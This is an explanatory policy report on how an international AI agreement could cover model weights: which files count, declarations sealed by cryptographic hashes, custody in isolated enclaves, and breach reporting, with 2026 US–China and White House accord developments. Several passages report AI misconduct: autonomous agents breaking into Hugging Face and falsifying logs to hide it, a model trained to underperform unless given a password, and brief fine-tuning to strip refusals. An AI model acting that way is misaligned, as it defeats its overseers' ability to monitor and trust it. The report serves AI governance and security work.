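# Custody, Security, Declaration and Breach-Reporting Terms for AI Model Weights in an AI Agreement, and What They Cost the Parties

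## Why an agreement would set rules for model weights before any leak

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. They start out close to random. An automatic procedure feeds the model text and other data and adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve. The finished numbers are stored in a file. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Anyone who has the file, some modest software and enough chips can run the model.

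Researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit or slow AI development, mostly out of fear that very capable systems could escape human control or help people build weapons. Such an agreement would govern what its parties (the states or companies that accept it) may train in future, but it must also cover the models they have already trained, because the weights can leak. Terms on weights would settle which models the agreement covers, where copies may exist, how strongly holders must protect them, and whom holders must tell after a breach. A holder is any organisation with a usable copy, whether a developer, a cloud company or a ministry. No international agreement known to be in force in December 2026 contains such terms, though there are draft treaties, voluntary company pledges, and a new dialogue between the United States and China.

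### Training costs millions, copying almost nothing

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recounts that a 2023 American executive order required developers to report above 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model of one trillion weights took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, ten thousand chips would need about 116 days. At an assumed rent of three dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about $83 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments.

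A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in under half an hour, and a drive that holds it costs a few hundred dollars at most. These are round assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, but no plausible change to them would close the gap of five orders of magnitude between the cost of training the model and the cost of copying it.

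The same cheapness explains why nobody can call an escaped copy back. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the store, and the police who find it have found it. A stolen file leaves the original where it was, so the owner may notice nothing, and a recovered drive proves nothing about the other copies that the thief may have made from it. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, watch for misuse and change the filters around the model. None of that machinery travels with the file. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights do travel, but a thief can train them out again. (Developers of open-weight models, who publish the file for anyone to download, accept all this on purpose.)

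### How one theft undoes a limit on training

Suppose two states agree to stop all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold Scher and colleagues use. A company in the first state already owns the 10²⁶ FLOP model described above. Inspectors in the second state count chips, read power meters and find no large training run, because there is none. Then a group in the second state breaks into the company's network and copies the model's weights. The second state now has a capability that the agreement denied it, even though the inspectors' reports are still accurate.

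Proposals to limit AI development rely on controlling computing power because it is easy to police. Scholefield and colleagues quote the standard description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Scher and colleagues also rely on it, since frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Running a finished model needs far fewer. Sixteen chips with about 190 gigabytes of memory each can hold a two-terabyte model. The MIRI draft also deliberately allows people to keep using existing AI, and its chip monitoring starts by distinguishing inference (running a model) from training. A stolen model would therefore look like permitted use unless inspectors could also check which model was running.

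The thief can also improve the model a little, because the draft requires no approval or monitoring for training runs below 10²² FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word), that is enough to train a trillion-weight model on about 1.7 billion more tokens. A hundred chips would finish in a little over a day. This is ample computation to train the model to stop refusing requests, though far too little to build a successor.

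A halt on AI development would make existing model weights more worth stealing, because a stolen model would keep its rank for as long as everyone else had stopped. In an open race, the theft is worth less, since the thief gets a single fixed model and none of the skill that made it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so stealing an American model in an open race saves perhaps half a year. The stronger incentive to steal under a halt is the main reason to write the rules on weights into the same text as the limits on training.

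Theft threatens the agreement only where the stolen model is well ahead of what the public already has, because nobody gains from stealing a model no better than one they can download for free. Scher and colleagues point out that many near-frontier models are only slightly above their threshold, and the two they name, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), are both open-weight models.

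### Four kinds of term, and why each comes first

Custody rules govern where copies of the weights may exist, who may handle them, and how holders may move or destroy them. They have to be in place before a leak because they work by keeping the number of copies small. A developer that has stored a model across a dozen data centres and two cloud companies, and given a few hundred employees access, cannot work out after a leak which copy escaped and may not even know how many copies there were.

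A security standard sets how strong an attacker the holder of the weights must be able to withstand. The usual scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, and comes from RAND, an American research institute. Today's laboratories fall well short of the upper levels. Isolated buildings, vetted staff and special hardware take a long time to put in place, and adding them after a theft does not protect the stolen weights.

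In a declaration, each party formally states which covered weights it holds and how it protects them. A declaration made before a leak gives the other parties a list to compare with a copy that turns up on a foreign server. It is also more credible than one made afterwards, when the party has a stake in whether the copy is traced to it.

A duty to report breaches is also easier to accept before there is a breach to report. A breach here means any unauthorised access to covered weights, or any copying or transfer of them, by an outsider, an insider or the model itself. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Agents with similar skills could carry weights out of their developer's own network.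 A company that has just lost its best model has strong reason to keep quiet, and so does its government, which would be telling an adversary that the weights are in circulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

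### Who could agree to such terms

The MIRI draft, one of the strictest proposals, is a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council. The parties would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴, locate existing chips and track new ones. The draft's overview covers information security only briefly. Under nonproliferation, it lists export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, but nothing on weights. Scher and colleagues include leaks among the costs of their plan, but they mean that verification might leak sensitive information. The draft's articles are more detailed, and the one on training reports is relevant to declarations.

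Scholefield and colleagues want a conditional treaty instead. Development above a compute threshold could continue, subject to audits of the developer's information security and governance as well as the models themselves. An international network of AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Requirements on an organisation's security practices are common in the proposals since 2023 that Scholefield and colleagues review, but the thresholds that trigger regulation range from 10²¹ FLOP in one draft treaty to 10²⁵ in the proposal of the campaign group PauseAI. Some proposals add a higher tier in which only a joint international laboratory may build models. That would cut the number of holders to one, but it would also give every spy service the same target.

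The choice between a halt on training and conditional limits affects how the parties secure model weights. After a halt, the parties guard a fixed list of the most powerful covered models. Under conditional limits, that list keeps growing, and each new model is more valuable than the last. But conditional limits also give developers a reason to protect their weights, because a developer that fails its security audit can lose permission to train. A developer under a halt has already lost that permission, so it needs some other reason to spend money on guarding its weights.

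An agreement between the United States and China alone would be quicker to negotiate than either treaty and would cover most of the developers that matter. It would not last indefinitely, though, and Scher and colleagues expect the next closest actor to catch up, probably within a couple of years, if nobody enforces the deal globally. The two governments would also have to turn their commitments into domestic obligations for companies, which hold most of the model weights.

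An accord among companies applies directly to those holders and needs no ratification. But it binds only the firms that sign, and only to the extent they choose.

### Where things stood in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories promise four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee.

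The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes from each of the accord's four layers, and none of the quoted wording concerns model weights, where companies keep them or how they would prevent theft. The quotations mention cybersecurity as a field in which companies should monitor what their models can do. The closest they come to a custody term is the promise that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This could be read generously to cover a model that copies itself out of its developer's network, but not theft by a foreign intelligence service or a bribed engineer.

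The accord could still come to cover the protection of weights in two ways. First, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, so the audit would cover weight protection if the company counted it among those controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Second, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Any custody term that covered only the six signatories would still leave out Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest clouds. Hindustan Times names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended and did not sign.

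The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which nearly match. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". Neither of the quoted passages mentions weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, came closest when he listed the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Stolen weights are one route by which such capabilities would spread. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described narrower aims, which were to exchange best practices for testing models before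 release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel's usefulness against theft will depend on the threshold for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson sorts incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Secretly copying a weight file fits none of these descriptions, because it causes no immediate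 injury or disruption and the attacker may not have used AI. If the negotiators want the channel to be used to report stolen weights, they will have to include that in its terms.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. On AI, they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it, which Bessent announced on television the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected.

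Both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date of that month's round of the dialogue, the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first session in September. Whether the delegations met on the 27th, and what they settled if they did, is unconfirmed. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, VOA reports. Trump's statement that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology is consistent with that view. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce on the agenda.

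## Deciding which weights are covered and what must be declared

A holder has to be able to look at a file on its own servers and tell whether the agreement covers it. Existing proposals mostly decide this with the same threshold they use to limit training. That threshold is a reasonable start, but the best test for weights is different because it applies to files that already exist rather than to models that have not been trained yet.

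### Training compute, tested capability or a list of names

The simplest test is how much computation went into training the model. Scher and colleagues use it throughout the MIRI draft, and the American executive order of 2023 used it too. The order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a much lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes (Federal Register, 2023). A developer can calculate its figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and can estimate it before training starts. Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over wording, citing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

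A numerical threshold also needs a rule for counting operations. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could argue that each operation should count as half of a 16-bit one. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the raw total or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A compute threshold goes out of date because training methods improve. If, for illustration, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, then in about four and a half years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as a 10²⁶ FLOP model today. The MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms, and it lets the head of its technical body change the threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is a sensible fix for a limit on training, but it is messier for weights, because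 a lower threshold suddenly covers old files that developers may have handed to hundreds of customers when no rule applied.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Rules on weights avoid this problem because the model already exists and someone can test it. Testing also catches a small model that has learned from a large model's outputs and is far more capable than its training compute suggests.

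Tests can miss a model's capabilities. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a model trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password, so that it looks harmless to an outside tester. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. Test results can also go out of date. Better prompting, new software tools or a little extra training can raise a model's score even when the weights have hardly changed, so a model that scored below the threshold in January may need another test in June.

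The United States has been trying a capability threshold since June 2026. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and use them to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer those models for government review before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", which makes it hard for developers to know whether their models are covered. In August, officials showed companies a definition that covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but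 they did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September summed up the government's message to industry as "you know what I mean".

That may work for a voluntary scheme among companies that talk to the White House every week, but it would not work between rivals. China could hardly accept a threshold known only to an American intelligence agency, and neither government would want to give the other its hacking tests. As a partial fix for the American scheme, Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen that officials update as the field advances.

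Listing the covered models by name leaves the least to interpret. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that each power had to scrap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them already published, so a list of the unpublished ones would fit on a page or two. But the list would go out of date whenever a developer finished another model, and it would omit any model the negotiators didn't know about.

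The three tests can be combined. Compute can determine which models a holder must initially declare, because the holder can calculate it alone. The parties can then use agreed tests to add small models that prove dangerous or remove large ones from coverage if they prove mediocre. An annex would list the covered models by name, and lawyers and inspectors would use it from day to day. If the agreement allowed new models under conditional limits, the parties would need to revise the annex several times a year.

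### Which files count

A model on the annex exists as many different files, because the developer saves the weights at intervals during training so that a crash does not waste the whole run. These saved versions are called checkpoints. If the developer of the 116-day run described earlier saved one every hour and deleted none, it would have about 2,800. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the run uses 1.1 × 10²⁶. A checkpoint from nine-tenths of the way through took slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so a literal reading would leave it out, although it is nearly as good as the finished model. The threshold therefore has to apply to the run, with every checkpoint covered except perhaps the earliest.

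The MIRI draft has a gap for fine-tuned versions, which developers make by training a finished model a little further. It bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, but its exemption for runs below 10²² applies even if the original model took 10²⁶. Each of these small runs produces a complete new set of weights with the abilities of the original. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that would record a model's total training compute "including all prior models used as inputs". Under that rule, the original model's 10²⁶ FLOP would count toward the fine-tuned version's total, so the version would stay above the threshold even if the developer renamed it.

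Inheritance can cover too many models. If a large model wrote some of the training text for a small one, the large model was arguably an input, so the small one would inherit the large model's compute. Developers train many small, harmless models this way. A drafter could limit automatic inheritance to files that contain the parent's weights in some form, and use the capability tests to decide whether models trained on the parent's outputs are covered.

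Making a compressed copy takes almost no computation. A holder can round each weight from sixteen bits to four, which shrinks the two-terabyte file in the earlier example to 500 gigabytes. The smaller model usually loses some accuracy, but it is still the same model for most purposes, and it is easier to steal and cheaper to run. A definition that covers only files "identical to" the original would miss it.

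An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded with it. An adapter with a billion weights takes up two gigabytes and is useless alone. If the main model is already covered, the adapter is of little extra use to a thief, unless it was made to remove the model's refusals. The adapter matters more when the main model is published and uncovered, and adding the adapter raises it above the capability threshold. The adapter is then the only part left to protect, and the agreement has to treat the pair as one model.

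Backups count as copies, though they are easy to forget. An encrypted backup is still a copy if anyone has the key. Running copies are hard to list individually because there can be thousands of them and the number changes with demand through the day. If each copy needs sixteen chips, a company that serves a model on 100,000 chips has 6,250 copies in chip memory. It would make sense to list stored copies one by one and declare only a maximum number of running copies for each site.

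One definition could cover most cases: covered weights are any file in any format, or any set of files the holder could combine, that would let the holder run a covered model or a version derived from its weights. This would clearly include backups, though lawyers would still argue about badly damaged or heavily altered versions.

### Which holders have to declare

The 2023 order required companies to report on weights if they were developing powerful models or showed an intent to do so. A cloud company or customer with a copy had no duty to report under that rule, though the developer would have had to include that holder when reporting who possessed the weights. The order's hardware rule was broader and required any company, individual or organisation with a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. An agreement on weights needs similarly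 broad wording, because a thief can use a customer's copy as well as the developer's.

When a developer stores weights on rented servers, it and the cloud company are both holders, and each may assume that the other has declared the copy. Under a double-entry system, the developer would list everyone who has received a copy, each recipient would list what it holds, and the verification body would compare the lists to catch omissions. However, cloud companies often cannot see what their customers store, particularly if it is encrypted, so their duty to declare would have to begin when the developer notifies them. Customers who only send requests to a model over the internet do not hold a copy, so they have nothing to declare.

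Military copies are the hardest to include. The Congressional Research Service reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed American national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Classified networks are therefore likely to hold some of the models an agreement would cover. Scher and colleagues apply their training-run reports to runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", and the same phrase would cover a defence ministry's weights. Harack and colleagues suggest an easier start, in which each state may exempt a small, fixed number of sites and the parties reduce that number over time. The other side would still learn something from the exemptions, because it would see how many sites a state exempted and how large they were.

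Powerful states negotiated a permanent exemption from the usual nuclear safeguards. In 2018, inspectors applied safeguards in 182 states, five of them under voluntary offer agreements, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Those five, the recognised nuclear-weapon states, choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection. If AI negotiators copied that arrangement, the two states with most of the world's powerful weights would have the lightest duty to declare them.

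### What goes into a declaration

The 2023 order is the closest domestic precedent. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers to report, on an ongoing basis, "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them. Developers also had to report how they defended the training process against sophisticated attackers. The order required reports on the location of computing clusters but did not explicitly require the location or number of copies of the weights. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

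Article IV of the MIRI draft requires states to disclose far more, but about training. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a state must give the agreement's technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total computation. The body's staff read the material under supervision, and the state logs their access. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and they may not take away storage devices or data. The technical body may also ask for checkpoints, including the finished model.

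Article IV has two weaknesses as a declaration of weights. First, it covers only training runs that start after the agreement takes effect, so the most powerful existing models, which no later run may legally surpass, would not appear in the reports unless someone trained them further. Second, a body that collects checkpoints also becomes a holder of weights, but the article requires only that it "maintain robust security practices", which is much vaguer than anything the draft requires of a chip owner.

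The draft's rules for chips are a better template. Each state must submit a register of its larger clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Weights would need the same kind of register, updated more often, because a holder can make a new copy in half an hour. That register could take the fields that identify a model from Harack and colleagues' registry: creator, digital fingerprint, training compute and test results.

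The sample below combines these sources for an invented model, the trillion-weight one of the earlier arithmetic.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Heron-2, version 3; derived from Heron-2 base |
| Basis for coverage | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including parent models |
| Cryptographic hash | 9f2c 71d0 … 8ae4 (256-bit, of the unencrypted file) |
| Format and size | 16 bits per weight; 2 terabytes |
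| Stored copies | 4: two at Site A, one at Site B, one offline backup at Site C |
| Running copies | At most 400 at Site A and 150 at Site B |
| Location | Sites A and B: western region; Site C: sealed |
| Custodian | Sites A and C: the developer; Site B: a cloud company; a named officer for each |
| Security level | SL3 required at all sites; assessed level sealed |
| Date of last change | 3 November 2026: one copy deleted at Site B |

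Every fine-tuned or compressed version would need its own hash, because its bytes differ. A developer with thousands of such versions could file one entry for the parent model and attach a list of hashes. The entry names an officer so that a specific person can answer when a copy goes missing. The verification body can check the date of last change against the holder's own records, which should list a deletion or new copy on the same day.

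### How a party can commit itself without revealing the file

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a public algorithm calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated one. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, estimate that finding two messages with the same 256-bit hash by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ calculations, and finding a message that matches a given hash would take about 2²⁵⁶. No computer could do either, so a party that has submitted the hash of its weights cannot swap in a different file later, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash.

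If an exact copy turns up on a foreign server, anyone can hash it and check the result against the declared hash. But if a thief rounds the weights or trains the model for an hour, the hash will no longer match. To prepare for this, a developer could divide the weights into blocks and declare a separate hash for each. After a leak, it could reveal a few blocks, show that they match the declared hashes, and compare their values with those in the suspect file. Light training changes most weights only slightly, so the values should still be similar. A careful thief could still rearrange the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, and investigators would then have to work out the new order before comparing values.

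The same technique can seal the rest of the declaration, but hashing alone would not hide a site's location. Philippe and colleagues worked out their scheme for North Korea's nuclear sites, using a grid of 151,200 points covering the country and its surroundings. An ordinary laptop could hash every point in moments and see which results match. The declaring state therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, which makes guessing impractical. The other side also contributes a random number, which proves that the state made the entry after receiving that number.

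Philippe and colleagues arrange the hashes in a tree so that the state can reveal one site without revealing the rest, which a single hash of the whole declaration would not allow. Each point on the grid has an entry, which describes a site or records that there is none. The state hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. It hands over only the top hash. To reveal a site later, it supplies that entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, and the other side repeats the calculation. If the result matches the top hash, the entry was in the original declaration. The other entries stay hidden, and because empty points have entries too, the tree does not reveal the number of sites.

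If the United States thought it had found an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open only the entry for that location. If the entry was empty, inspectors would visit the site. North Korea would therefore risk detection from the first day if it omitted a site.

For weights, the entries would be data centres rather than points on a map, and each could have an inner layer (number of copies, security level) that stays sealed until an inspection. But the North Korean plan starts with a freeze, in which the state agrees not to move weapons between sites and satellites watch for convoys. Satellites cannot detect a file transfer, so a sealed declaration of weights may be wrong by the evening of the day it is sealed. Philippe and colleagues describe a version in which the state signs a new declaration every period and includes the hash of the previous one,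 so that it cannot rewrite its history. Weekly or even daily declarations would add little data, since each top hash is only 256 bits long.

Sealing a declaration proves only that the party has not changed it since. Harack and colleagues warn that its contents could be false, and that the lie could go undetected for a long time because of the delay before opening. They recommend opening some entries, chosen at random or by the other side. The hash algorithm used for sealing can also become insecure over time. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose an algorithm it trusts and that the parties combine the two, which keeps the seal secure as long as either algorithm is.

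### Why an accurate declaration can still be incomplete

Nuclear safeguards are the obvious model for checking a declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, relies mainly on material accounting, with seals and cameras in support, and its inspectors take their own measurements, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. The accounting works like a bank statement:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

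Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89.9, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the missing tenth of a kilogram. This method works because stealing plutonium reduces the amount left at the plant.

In the sample entry, the developer starts with five copies, deletes one, and ends with four, so the equation balances. It would still balance if an engineer copied the file to a drive and took it home, because the declared sites would still hold four copies, each with the right hash. Inspectors could check every line of the declaration and find it correct without detecting the copy on the drive.

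IAEA training slides distinguish between verifying correctness, which means confirming that declared material has not been diverted, and verifying completeness, which means gaining assurance that no undeclared material exists. Nuclear accounting helps with both, because undeclared material taken from a declared stock leaves a shortfall. But it does not reveal a separate programme that never touches the declared stock, such as the one Iraq ran before 1991. The additional protocol was introduced to address this gap, and it gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2018 it was in force in 129 of the 174 states with comprehensive agreements. For weights, accounting verifies correctness but gives almost no evidence of completeness, so an agreement would depend even more on an equivalent of the protocol's wider access.

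The parties can still count chips, and a hidden copy does nothing until someone runs it on them. Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for chip time, in which a data centre shows that its chips spent enough of their hours on known work to leave too few for a violation. They designed this to detect large training runs, not the much smaller job of running a stolen model. The MIRI register also leaves out clusters no more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips. The four-bit version of the sample model needs 500 gigabytes of memory, and eight H100s have 640. One ordinary eight-chip server could therefore run a compressed copy for a small group of users without appearing on the register.

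A party can honestly promise that its list is correct and that it has searched for other copies, and it can accept a penalty if an undeclared copy it knew about turns up, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. If the agreement demands a "complete" declaration without acknowledging this limit, an honest party would be in breach whenever an employee forgot a backup. The duty should therefore be to declare every copy that the holder knows of or could find by a reasonable search. Inspectors can check the declared sites, but finding undeclared copies will depend largely on intelligence, insiders and luck.

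### When the declaration becomes a target list

North Korea objects to declaring its nuclear sites because the list would show the United States where to strike if talks failed. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, found most states reluctant to make even baseline declarations of warheads. Declaring weights exposes them to theft as well as attack. A spy service that read an unsealed copy of the sample entry would learn which three sites to target, which of them has the weakest defences, and who has custody.

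Some parties may want the sites to be vulnerable. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips in a few known places, because other states could disable them if someone broke the agreement. A government that fears being accused of a breach would see this as a disadvantage.

Declaring only a vague location is the simplest protection. Scher and Thiergart note that chips could be made to report only their general location, and Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces would accept nothing more precise. But where data centres cluster, as in Northern Virginia, a location precise enough to tell one building from the next may already be too precise for a military site, so Harack and colleagues think civilian and military chips may need separate rules. Vague locations protect weights less than they seem to, because large data centres are visible from orbit and often appear in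 company announcements. An attacker does not know which of them stores the covered weights or how well each is defended, so those are the details to seal first.

Delaying disclosure works for things that move, such as submarines, because last month's position is of little use today. It protects weights less, because moving them is risky and they tend to stay in the same secure building. A list of last quarter's sites is probably still accurate. Delay is more useful at the start of an agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest beginning with a long gap between sealing a declaration and opening it, then shortening the gap as the parties gain confidence.

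Governments have also exchanged the full details in secret. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. This kept the details from third parties but not from the adversary, and both sides already had satellites that could find missile silos. The 2025 *Demonstrative Verification Report* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, outlines an arrangement that would reveal less. A state seals its declaration of silos, a public random-number generator helps select some of them, and satellites confirm that those are empty.

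Checking weights would require people or equipment inside the building instead of a satellite, but the random selection would work the same way. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in American government systems could make those systems a target, and an international registry would be a more valuable target. Storing only the top hashes and the few entries that inspections have opened would also protect the verification body, because someone who broke into its registry would not find the rest of the list.

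## Writing the custody rules: where copies may be kept and how they may move

A declared list of four copies stays accurate only if nobody can secretly make a fifth. The most detailed template for rules to prevent this is a voluntary standard for companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI laboratory could protect its weights against the most capable spy services. It is a first draft, dated March 2026, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and each company chooses which of its models need them. An agreement would instead require them for the models listed in its annex.

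Heron-2, an invented model with a trillion weights, can illustrate how the rules would work from its first day of training until its developer deletes it.

### Training and storage in one building

The draft centres on the weight enclave, an isolated part of a data centre and the only place where systems may read covered weights directly. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's inner workings happen there. A larger company network surrounds the enclave and has no connection to the internet. Staff work on this network, and AI models run their own research experiments there in confined environments. The outer network may link several sites, but each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

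An agreement could therefore require the developer to train Heron-2 inside a single declared enclave, hash every checkpoint it means to keep, and delete the others within, say, thirty days. The software industry already has a format for the hashing, described by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025), in which a digital signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes. One signed list per checkpoint would supply the hash for the declaration, and anyone who received a copy could use the list to check that it had arrived intact.

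Some developers spread one training run across several data centres, which the single-building rule would make much harder. The sites have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights, and a full set of corrections is about as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may be infeasible under their rule. They suggest one workaround, which they call speculative, in which couriers carry drives between the sites once a day. A company that has already built clusters in three states is unlikely to want to work this way.

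Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk about the task force's work, reported that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A storage rule would end that by allowing holders to keep covered weights only in declared enclaves or encrypted backups, up to a fixed number of copies, with the key to each backup kept at a different site. Companies have begun to do some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a developer's account of its own practice, mentions restricted storage locations but not how many there are.

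The draft does not specify whether an enclave has to be a separate building, a room or just a rack of machines. An agreement would have to specify this, because if a rack were enough, a holder could comply while running a hundred enclaves in one hall, each with its own outside connection.

### Signed code and two people

The chips in an enclave may run only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may open an interactive coding session there. A researcher who wants to study how Heron-2 represents some concept has to write the analysis elsewhere, submit it for testing, wait for the signature and then receive the results through the enclave's boundary. This hampers exploratory research, which usually means trying something, looking at the result and trying again a minute later.

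Approving programs one by one also leaves a gap, since someone can run several harmless operations in an order that moves data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that chips could accept only approved sequences of operations, or that developers could fuse many operations into a few large programs and check each as a whole. They list as an open question whether either would work for ordinary training and research.

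The draft requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian from the highest of five vetting tiers. Custodians fill in a disclosure form modelled on the American government's clearance questionnaire, sit for interviews, are rescreened every 13 months and accept restrictions on their work after they leave. Two authorised people must always be in the secure area, and a custodian must escort everyone else, including staff from the second-highest tier.

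Anthropic has used a lighter version of this rule since at least 2025. To access the weights, an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. The draft lets holders enforce the rule with either split cryptographic keys or a multi-person approval workflow. Split keys are harder to bypass, because an administrator who controls the approval software may be able to skip the approval step. With split keys, each of the two people holds part of the information needed to form the decryption key, so the administrator can't get around the second person.

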